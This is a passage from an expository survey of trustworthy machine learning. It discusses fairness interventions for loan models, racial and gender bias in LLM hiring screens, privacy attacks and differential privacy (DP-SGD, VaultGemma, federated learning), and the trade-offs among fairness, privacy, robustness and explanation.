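Before training, a lender can collect more records from a group it has few of, change how often each record appears in the training data, or remove features that reveal group membership. Deleting only the protected attribute often achieves little, because a postcode or school may reveal the same information. But *The Pokémon Theorem* shows that, when repayment rates differ between groups, removing group information both overall and among people with the same outcome removes all the predictive signal. Balancing the training data can also hide a disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data appeared to produce parity on the usual measures, but a comparison with audit data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

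During training, the developer can add a penalty for unfairness to the loss. Pfau and Jung (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, describe this approach for human values in general. For fairness, the learner would minimise

average loss + α × (gap between groups)

A larger α allows more errors in order to shrink the gap. Elzayn and Goldin tested this kind of penalty on the COMPAS data. As they raised it, the targeted imbalance fell, but miscalibration and total unfairness grew, because the model became less accurate. They found a similar pattern with methods from two widely used fairness toolkits. Other training aims can also work against fairness. For example, methods that protect privacy can widen the gaps between groups.

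After training, the lender can set a different approval threshold for each group, which can equalise approval rates or error rates without retraining the model. In the loan example, approving eight more people from group B would raise the ratio of approval rates to exactly 0.8 and satisfy the four-fifths rule. Full demographic parity would take 70 more approvals. Only 20 of the group B applicants the model refused would repay, so at least 50 of the 70 would default, and the repayment rate among approved group B applicants would fall from 75% to 65% or lower.

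With separate thresholds, two people with the same score can also get different decisions because of their group, which may be unlawful. The lender has to know each applicant's group to apply the thresholds. A correction that works for each attribute separately may fail for combinations. For example, a model could treat men and women equally, and treat two ethnic groups equally, yet disadvantage women from one of those groups.

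### Bias in language models

Employers now use language models to screen job applicants, and researchers test these models with pairs of résumés that differ only in signs of race or sex. This checks a simple case of individual fairness, since the candidates are the same in every way that should matter.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models, acting as hiring managers, whether to offer candidates a phone interview. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, with only the names differing within each pair. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured names associated with white people by 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment found that human recruiters at 108 large US companies favoured such names by 1.6 points. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no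 clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, whereas ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

The reversal may come from changes in how companies train models' behavior after the initial training on text, but Gao and colleagues did not test this. The newest model they tested was from April 2026, so the strongest current models could behave differently. They also used a single prompt and required a one-word answer, which may make a model look fairer than it would in an office.

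Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found this problem. In simple tests, models instructed to avoid bias showed almost none. When the researchers added a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points despite the same anti-bias instructions. The gaps favoured Black and female candidates. They also appeared when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal them.

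Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by editing the models' activations. They averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups, such as men and women, and used the difference to find a direction u that represents sex. During each run, they replaced an activation v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Every candidate then looks equally male and female along u. Gaps typically fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by less than half a percent for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. As with other work on activations, an employer needs access to the model's internals and has to know which attributes to look for. The résumés in one of the two test frameworks also all came from information technology.

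Results for one decision may not carry over to another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They prompted five mostly older models to estimate a salary, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

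Part of this gap came from wording. The résumés used adjectives such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions, and a model might treat those words as relevant to pay. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a test on 300 résumés with identical descriptions, changing only the name, title and pronouns. The male details still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

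A model's hiring decisions can depend on the job advert as well as the résumé. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in an advert led some models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. To check whether its system is fair, an employer would have to test its own model with its own adverts and prompts, and repeat the test whenever it changes any of them. The loan decisions described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from minority religions, suggest that lenders should do the same.

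### Unjust data, institutions and purposes

Critics object that a model can pass all of these tests and still contribute to injustice, because the metrics treat recorded outcomes as correct. COMPAS data record arrests, and if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a perfectly calibrated score will reproduce the difference. A lender that has charged group B higher interest may have caused some of the defaults that now count against that group. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that their measures can miss unfairness that comes from mismeasured data or from bias in other institutions.

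A system's purpose can also be unjust. If a company uses a model to find people who will accept a ruinous loan, the model can have equal error rates across groups and still help the company exploit people in each of them. Byrne (2022), in *Can we ensure machine learning models are trustworthy?*, observes that decision-makers' goals often leave out social justice.

Byrne also argues that it is hard to establish whether a human panel discriminated, because its members' reasons are ambiguous. With a model, an investigator can examine the data, the goal and the trade-offs, and rerun a decision with one detail changed. The pairs of résumés show how much this can reveal, since no recruiter could judge 24,024 pairs of candidates without remembering any of them. But a person harmed by a decision usually cannot run such a test. Byrne describes a woman who appealed after a promotions panel passed her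 over for a male colleague, and who had to disclose sensitive information about herself to build a case. If a model had contributed to the decision, she would also have needed access to it and its data.

The reply is a convincing defence of measurement, but it does not answer the objection about purpose, because comparing groups cannot determine whether a company should offer a ruinous loan to anyone. Bad data are easier to address. A lender that suspects its past interest rates caused defaults can compare borrowers from both groups who paid the same rate, and correct its records before computing any metrics.

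## Privacy: limiting what a model reveals about its training data

A lender that checks its model for fairness needs records of its borrowers' sex, ethnicity and repayments. Even if the lender secures its database, a model trained on those records can reveal parts of them. Testers check whether someone could use the model to infer that a particular person's record was in the training data or to infer personal attributes the person never disclosed. They also check whether the model repeats passages of its training text.

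### Membership inference and hidden attributes

*Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in the training data. This may be harmless if a lender trained its model on every borrower. But if the lender used only borrowers who fell behind on their payments, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data also learns that the neighbour fell behind. The inference is possible because a model usually has a lower loss on its training records than on similar records from elsewhere.

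Researchers often measure the success of a membership inference attack by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test one of the strongest known attacks. When a model went through its training data once, as is common for large language models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was 0.553 for the largest. For a model with 44 million parameters, going through half the data twice instead of all of it once raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

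*LLM-CEG* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.876 for a fine-tuned model (one trained further on more specialised data) that had memorised nearly all of that data. A small loan model trained many times on the same 9,000 records may therefore be more exposed than a much larger language model. Because the AUC is an average, a few unusual borrowers could be easy to identify even if it is low.

Researchers measure *attribute inference* by testing how well a classifier can guess something that the data should conceal. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) does this by trying to guess reviewers' gender from customer reviews that software had rewritten for privacy. A correct guess does not prove that a model leaked someone's record, because the model may have learned a general pattern, such as that most nurses are women, and applied it to a nurse who was never in the data. Testers therefore have to compare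 guesses about people in the training data with guesses about similar people outside it.

### Memorised text

Language models can also repeat passages of their training text. The usual test gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Models are more likely to memorise passages that appear more than once in the training data, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models memorise more.

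Output that matches the training data does not always show memorisation, because a good model can guess predictable text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the same test on 5,000 Wikipedia passages that the language model OLMo 2 32B was trained on and on 5,000 passages from articles that appeared after its training data ended. When the model had to produce 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

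Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on whole books, comparing the results with those for newer books by the same authors. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none of *Killer Instinct*. Much of the memorised text would be practically impossible to extract from the model. With up to 100,000 tries for each passage, a tester could expect to recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The least likely passages had about one chance in 10²¹ of being reproduced on each try, so at a thousand tries per second, recovering one would probably take longer than the age of the universe.

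Commercial products can leak training text too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 2025 tests, two of four deployed models reproduced 70% to 77% of a novel almost word for word when simply asked to.

Language models usually reproduce much less training text from ordinary prompts than from the opening of a training document. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the outputs of three models with their complete training data. The longest matching stretch averaged 25 to 32 tokens when the prompt was the opening of a training document, and 13 to 18 when it was an ordinary sentence. In three of four comparisons, the models reproduced about as much text with no prompt as with training openings, or more, but most of it was software licences, code and templates.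 These results are fairly reassuring about accidental leaks, but an average over mostly harmless text is a poor guide to the risk that a model will reveal one rare personal record.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and text extraction, so a model that passes one test may still fail the other. As in robustness testing, a failed attack is also weak evidence of safety.

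### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any method can reveal, much as a robustness certificate covers every attack within its radius. A learner M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The learner has to use randomness, so the same data can produce different models. Here ε measures privacy loss, not the size of a change to an input. If ε is small, any result is almost as likely with a person's data as without it. δ allows for rare results that break the e^ε limit. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published one of the lender's 9,000 records at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/9,000.

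*Randomised response*, a survey technique from the 1960s, is a simple example. Suppose the lender asks borrowers whether they have ever concealed a debt. Each borrower secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the borrower flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The answer is true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and false with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who concealed a debt as from someone who did not, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Here δ is zero.

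If an observer thought there was a 50% chance that a borrower had concealed a debt, hearing "yes" raises that to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 75%

An observer who started at 10% would end at 25%. In general, the answer can multiply the odds by at most e^ε.

The lender can still learn about borrowers as a group. If a share p of them concealed a debt, a share 1/4 + p/2 will say "yes" on average. If 350 of 1,000 borrowers say "yes", the lender estimates that p is 20%. Protecting privacy in this way widens the margin of error to about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 points if everyone had told the truth.

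Repeating a question weakens the privacy guarantee. If borrowers answer the same question twice with new coin flips, ε doubles to 2 ln 3, and two "yes" answers can raise an observer's belief from 50% to 90%. But nobody can weaken the guarantee by analysing the published answers unless they also have other access to the raw data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property post-processing invariance. It means that a private model keeps its guarantee whatever its users do with it.

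### Training a model privately

Most learners adjust a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the learner computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, alters this process so that no single example has much influence:

1. The learner picks a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each one.
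2. It clips any gradient longer than a limit C, by multiplying gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σC to each number in the total, and divides by the batch size B.
4. It uses the result to update the weights, and adds the privacy loss of that step to a running total. Training must stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

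If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. Even a borrower with a very unusual record can therefore move the total by at most 1, and the noise helps hide whether that borrower was in the batch.

Developers use software called a privacy accountant to calculate a limit on the total privacy loss. Adding up the ε of every step would greatly overstate the loss, and keeping that sum at 2 over 100,000 steps would require an ε of only 0.00002 per step. The accountant calculates a tighter limit from how the noise combines across steps. The calculation can also include the random choice of batches, which lowers the limit further because an observer does not know which steps used a given record.

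The noise in the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B, so a larger batch reduces it. Private training therefore needs very large batches, and a lender with only 9,000 records would find it hard to combine a small ε with good accuracy.

### How to read a stated ε

A stated ε means little unless the developer also specifies the unit it protects. Suppose the lender sets an ε of 1 for each loan. For a borrower with one loan, an observer's belief can then rise from 50% to at most 73%. For a borrower with five loans, the combined ε can reach 5, so the belief can rise to more than 99%. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), a study of medical images, protects each X-ray separately, so its guarantee is weaker for patients with several.

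NIST published guidelines on evaluating differential privacy claims in March 2025. In the draft, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near and Darais (2023) warn that two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if they protect different units. They also note that private algorithms, like cryptography, are easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing software libraries where possible.

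Even for the same unit, ε is an upper limit on leakage, not an estimate of it. An ε of 8 would allow an attacker's belief that particular data was used in training to rise from 50% to 99.97%. Yet in the *LLM-CEG* tests, a model with an ε of 8 resisted membership inference as well as one with an ε of 0.5. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* found that some text-rewriting methods leaked almost nothing measurable at an ε of 1,000 or more, while others leaked more at a smaller ε. A model with a large ε may therefore leak little, but its mathematical guarantee is weak, so the developer is relying on the attacks that testers happened to try.

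### VaultGemma and the cost of privacy

*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) presented a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, then the largest with public weights to be trained privately from the start. No larger successor seems to have followed by late 2026. Developers more often add privacy only during fine-tuning, which leaves the original training data unprotected.

VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. Google achieved this by training with batches of about 518,000 sequences over 100,000 steps. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. If someone's data appear in only one sequence, an attacker who is 50% sure that the sequence was used in training can become at most about 88% sure. But the training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy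 separately. Seven copies could raise ε to 14 and make δ much larger, which would leave very weak protection. The guarantee means little for someone whose details appear on hundreds of pages.

In practice, VaultGemma seems to memorise very little. The VaultGemma Team tested it on about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, whereas every other Gemma model had some.

Besides affecting fairness and explanation, private training makes models less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of correct claims. The table combines their results with scores from the VaultGemma Team.

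| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% | VaultGemma Team |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% | VaultGemma Team |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% | VaultGemma Team |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% | Ramesh and colleagues |
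| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% | Ramesh and colleagues |

VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 is a newer design. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data as VaultGemma and also did better on both kinds of article, with 49.4% and 50.3%, but it has twice as many parameters.

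Privately trained models lose factual knowledge partly because DP-SGD limits the influence of any detail that appears in only a few examples, whether it is someone's diagnosis or the capital of a small country. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts even at 60. The experiment used a small, old model, and larger batches might lower these thresholds. The private models often wrote something false in place of the facts they had failed to learn.

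### Federated learning, encryption and unlearning

*Federated learning* trains a model on data from many devices or organisations. In the original version, each phone computes a gradient from its own data and sends only the gradient to a server, which combines the gradients and updates the model. The raw data stays on the phones, so there is no central database of raw data to steal. But a gradient can reveal something about the data used to compute it, and the finished model can still memorise text.

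*Secure aggregation* hides each contribution from the server. Suppose one phone holds 5 and another holds 7. They agree on a random number, such as 40, which one adds and the other subtracts, so the server receives 45 and −33. It can calculate the total of 12 without learning either phone's number. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a server perform calculations on data that it cannot decrypt. Both methods protect data during a calculation, but a developer still needs differential privacy to limit what the result reveals to the people who receive it.

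*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google has combined these kinds of protection for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Phones upload encrypted training data with a policy that names the only programs allowed to process it. The programs run in *trusted execution environments*, secure areas of a processor that hide data from the server's operator and can prove which code is running. Outsiders could not check what the server did in the older system, but Google now publishes the policies and code, so they can check that the training is differentially private.

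In a live test, a model trained with Google's new system matched the existing English model on measures such as typing speed, with about a third of the privacy loss (0.215 instead of 0.641 under zCDP, a variant of differential privacy). With δ at 10⁻¹⁰, a standard conversion gives an ε of about 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one, a reduction of less than half. So far, Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations.

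*Machine unlearning* tries to remove a record's influence after training, for example because a borrower has withdrawn consent. The surest method is to retrain the model without the record. This takes little computation for a small loan model but an enormous amount for a large language model, so researchers have developed faster methods that adjust the existing weights. It is hard to show that these methods work, because the ideal check would compare the adjusted model with one trained without the record, and a developer who had that model could simply use it instead. Unlearning also cannot protect information that the old model has already revealed, and someone who kept a copy of the old model could compare it with the new one to find out what changed.

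### Leakage and appropriate use

Suppose a clinic gives its patients' records to a lender, which trains a loan model on them with a very small ε. The model reveals almost nothing about any one patient, but the patients described their illnesses to get treatment, not to help a lender set interest rates. In her theory of *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. On this view, the clinic violated its patients' privacy when it handed over the records, whatever the value of ε.

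Differential privacy offers partial protection. Near and Darais describe it as a guarantee that any harm from an analysis could have happened even if you had not contributed your data. A patient therefore risks little by taking part, but refusing offers little protection either. If a model learns that people with a certain illness default on loans more often, it can rate someone with that illness as a higher risk even if their record was never in the data. Differential privacy allows this by design, because a model that could not learn general patterns would be useless.

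The objection is therefore valid when ε is treated as a measure of privacy as a whole. IBM's definition of privacy includes collecting only the data necessary and telling people what happens to it, and differential privacy ensures neither. Near and Darais add that differential privacy does not protect data during collection and storage, and that a breach of the raw data would nullify its guarantee.

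Limits on leakage still matter for appropriate use, because a lender cannot keep a promise to use medical details only for payment holidays if others can recover those details from its model. Google's policies for Gboard also restrict use directly, by specifying, before anyone uploads data, which programs can process it. A similar policy could stop the lender from using the clinic's records to set interest rates, but someone would first have to decide that this use is wrong.

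## How the five principles support and obstruct one another

A lender applies all five principles to the same model and records, so a change it makes for one principle can help or harm another. For example, private training protects borrowers' records but may make the model less accurate for a small group of borrowers. The lender can discover this only by collecting data on who belongs to that group.

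### Where one principle helps another

Explanations can expose unfairness, as they did when counterfactuals for some Black law students included a change of race. Disclosure supports every other principle, because outsiders can check a lender's claim about its approval gap or ε only if the lender reveals how it arrived at the figure.

Robust training can make explanations easier to read. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) examined which pixels most affected the loss of image models. These pixels matched features that people recognise more closely in models trained to resist attacks than in ordinary models. The benefit may not extend to loan records. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) notes that robust features in data other than images often match nothing that people perceive.

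Robust training can also limit how much an attack widens a gap between groups. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. An ordinary neural network predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, and an attack on features such as age and working hours widened that gap by 5.58 percentage points. With adversarial training, the attack widened it by only 0.58 points. But adversarial training did not reduce the existing gap, which was about 18 points on unaltered data with either kind of training.

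Differential privacy and robustness both limit how much a result can change when something else changes slightly. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record in the training data can affect which model the learner returns, while robustness limits how much a small change in the input can affect a finished model's output. A loan model trained with a tiny ε, meaning a strong privacy guarantee, can therefore still reverse its decision when an applicant's income changes by £1.

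Privacy and robustness can each weaken the other. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) shows mathematically how DP-SGD can make a small neural network easier to attack. The privacy noise pushes the weights in random directions unrelated to the classes, and an attacker can exploit this by moving an input along those directions. Conversely, adversarial training can increase the influence of individual training examples. Cresswell cites a study by Song and colleagues in which all six defences against adversarial examples made membership inference more successful.

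### Private training and small groups

Clipping and noise in DP-SGD can both hurt a group with few examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500, so a batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, compared with nearly 30 of each of the other digits.

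Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, while those for the common digits were below 3. The model had more to learn about the 8s, and their large gradients partly made up for their small number. A clipping limit of 1 shortens a gradient of length 12 by eleven twelfths and one of length 3 by two thirds. The noise then obscures what remains of the signal from the 8s more easily, because fewer examples contribute to it.

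Without privacy protection, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Clipping alone reduced the figure for 8s to 93%. With both clipping and noise, the model recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. Tests on data about people showed similar patterns. When only 500 of 30,000 training photographs showed darker-skinned faces, private training reduced the accuracy of gender classification more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones.

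The harm is less consistent than these results suggest. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested six datasets with an ε of 5. Private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. Choosing training settings for the private model, instead of reusing the ordinary model's, narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets and removed the added disparity on one. The result also depended on the metric. In the income data, the gap in accuracy widened, but the gap in AUC (here, how well the model ranks high earners above others) did not.

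Other changes of method can also help. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) describes a version of DP-SGD that adjusts the clipping limit during training, but never below a set minimum. This preserves more of the rare groups' gradients and raises accuracy for the worst-served class. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that privacy had no visible effect on one simple method of generating artificial records that imitate real ones. Modelling each group separately reduced disparities without privacy, but disadvantaged the minority group under strong privacy.

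The most encouraging results come from models first trained on public data. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model trained on 14 million public images, using chest X-rays and differential privacy. With an ε of 8, the model reached an AUC of 89.24%, against 89.97% without differential privacy. On a second X-ray collection, they found that the private model's gaps between patients of different ages, sexes and races were not systematically worse than the non-private model's.

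Xu and Chen warn that this approach becomes less effective as the public and private data grow less alike. It can still work when the two differ greatly, as ordinary photographs and X-rays do. But a lender may have no public loan records that would give its model a comparable start.

Privacy noise can even narrow a gap, though not always in a way that helps anyone. In *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026), Nichani, Hsu and colleagues measure how easily the best possible model could separate two outcomes, such as repayment and default, within each group. If each outcome follows a bell curve with the same spread, the measure is

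separability = (distance between the two centres)² / [8 × (variance + noise variance)]

They add the noise to the data itself, not to the gradients as DP-SGD does. The table shows the formula applied to two of their examples.

| Example | Noise variance | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise widens the gap | 0 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| | 1 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Noise narrows the gap | 0 | 0.42 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
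| | 1 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

In the second outcome, predictions become harder for both groups, and the gap narrows only because group B loses almost all of its advantage. Nichani and colleagues describe this as privacy helping fairness, but a lender that reported only the smaller gap would hide that its model had become worse for everyone.

### Robust training, accuracy and gaps between classes

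Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which robustness must reduce accuracy. Each input has one strong feature, which indicates the right answer 95% of the time, and many weak features that are only slightly related to it. A model that averages the weak features can be right more than 99% of the time, because their errors cancel out. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature slightly can make the average point to the wrong answer, while the same small shift cannot reverse the strong feature.

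For this problem, they prove that

robust accuracy ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × e

Here p is the reliability of the strong feature and e is the model's error rate on unaltered inputs. If p is 0.95, a model with an error rate of 1% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues reply that real image collections do not have this structure. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, while the usual attack can change each pixel by at most 0.031. If the classes really are this far apart, a model that assigned every image to the nearest class would be perfectly accurate and robust.

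Building this model would require knowing every possible image in each class, so the proof does not show developers how to train it. But it suggests that training methods cause much of the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that robust models did much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this difference for two robust methods and improved their test results. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model is now about one percentage point less accurate on unaltered images than a standard model, although it needed a much larger network and more data.

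The conflict is probably harder to avoid with loan data. Two applicants can have the same income and debts, yet one repays and the other defaults. Because the data for repayers and defaulters overlap, the argument based on well-separated images does not apply.

Robust training can also distribute errors unevenly across classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an image model on equal numbers of examples from each class. Switching from ordinary to adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered images from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars and from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats. On images altered to fool it, the adversarially trained model recognised 66% of cars and 17% of cats.

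Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen with two bell-shaped classes, one compact and one more scattered. Ordinary training puts the boundary nearer the compact class, which leaves room for the scattered one. Adversarial training treats the classes as if an attacker had moved their centres closer together. The best boundary then shifts towards the scattered class, so accuracy rises for the compact class and falls for the scattered one.

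Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that normally trained models also produce unequal results across classes, and that adversarial training tended to increase the differences. *GF-Score* (2026) cites their finding that robust accuracy can vary by more than 30 percentage points between classes.

Newer methods reduce the problem by giving difficult classes more weight or more protection during training. *DAFA* (2024) reports higher robust accuracy for the worst class with no loss in the average. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports large gains for cats and deer but slight losses for some of the strongest classes.

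These studies compare the classes a model chooses between, such as cats, rather than groups of people, but a similar mechanism could harm a group whose financial records are more varied than other people's. Correcting for unfairness can also move a model's decision boundary closer to the training examples. Cresswell cites work by Tran and colleagues showing that this makes those examples easier to attack.

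### Explanations, audits and disclosure

If a model has memorised a borrower's record, its outputs may vary differently around that record than around one outside its training data. A LIME explanation summarises how the outputs vary near one case, so an attacker can use it to infer whether the borrower was in the training data. Cresswell cites several demonstrations of such attacks.

Private training makes this leak less serious but can also make explanations less faithful. In a study by Saifullah and colleagues that Cresswell describes, explanations deteriorated severely across many types of model and data. A lender can instead add privacy noise to the explanations, which also protects the applicant's own details. The same refusal would then come with a different explanation each time someone asked, and an applicant could reasonably doubt all of them.

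Explanations can also create unfairness. Dai and colleagues found that post-hoc explanations of neural networks are often more faithful for some groups than for others. Loan applicants from a group with less faithful explanations would then find it harder to work out why a lender refused them, even if the decisions themselves were fair.

Fairness checks conflict with privacy more directly, because the lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Rivas and Frank kept sex out of their models' inputs but still used it to train and test the models. A lender that did the same would have to collect and store that information, and someone could steal it.

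Randomised response offers a partial solution. In the earlier example, each group had 500 applicants, and the model approved 62% of group A and 48% of group B. If applicants state their group using the coin-flip method, each statement is true with probability 3/4. The approval rates for the stated groups will average 58.5% and 51.5%. Because the groups are the same size, the lender can double this 7-point gap to recover the true gap of 14 points. Doubling increases the margin of error from about 6 points to about 12, so the lender would need four times as many applicants to measure the gap as precisely as it could if it knew everyone's true group.

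Training a model to be fair can also affect privacy, because it gives small groups more weight, which can lead the model to memorise their records. Cresswell reports that fairness methods can protect against standard membership inference attacks while increasing vulnerability to attacks that take group membership into account. A lender that tested its fair model only against the standard attack could wrongly conclude that the model was safer.

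Disclosing how a defence works can help attackers. RobustBench's evaluators used public information about one model's MeanSparse technique to adapt their attack, which lowered the model's score. A criminal could have used the same information. But if the developers had kept the technique secret, users would have gone on believing the higher score.

Secrecy also gives limited protection. Tsipras and colleagues explain that models trained on similar data tend to rely on the same weak features, so an attacker can design an attack on a substitute model and it will often work on the original. Differential privacy does not depend on secrecy, since its guarantee holds even against someone who knows exactly how the learner works. A lender has good reason to keep its weights and borrowers' records confidential, but much less reason to withhold its test results or the limits of its data.

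### Which conflicts are unavoidable?

The strongest proof of a conflict concerns privacy and exact fairness. Nichani and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Cummings and colleagues, who showed that no learner can guarantee both and still be usefully accurate. The reason is easiest to see when δ is zero, because changing one record then cannot make a possible model impossible. Changing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, so a model that the learner might return for one is possible for all of them. A learner that is always exactly fair could therefore return only models that are fair on every dataset, such as one that approves everyone.

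The proof applies only to exact fairness, and Cummings and colleagues also found a private learner that is approximately fair. Mangold and colleagues later showed that the difference in fairness between private and non-private models shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of training data. If the theorem's assumptions held, a lender with ten times as many records could expect about a tenth of the difference.

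The other proofs also hold only under narrow conditions. Robustness necessarily conflicts with accuracy on the artificial data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, and with equal accuracy across classes when the data consist of two bell-curve classes separated by a straight boundary. Outside those conditions, the evidence comes from experiments, whose results vary with the data, the method and the metric.

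Cresswell goes further and argues that conflicts between principles are pervasive. He considers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification, which means measuring how sure a model is of its answers. For each of the ten pairs, he finds examples in which pursuing either principle harms the other, although he discusses only a few methods for each principle. He concludes that developers cannot make a system trustworthy by adding a separate fix for each principle and have to consider all the relevant principles together.

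The examples support this conclusion less well than he suggests. He deliberately looked for harm, and one example in each direction shows only that harm can occur, not how often or how severely. Private training is among his clearest cases, yet Demelius and colleagues found a wider accuracy gap on only four of six datasets.

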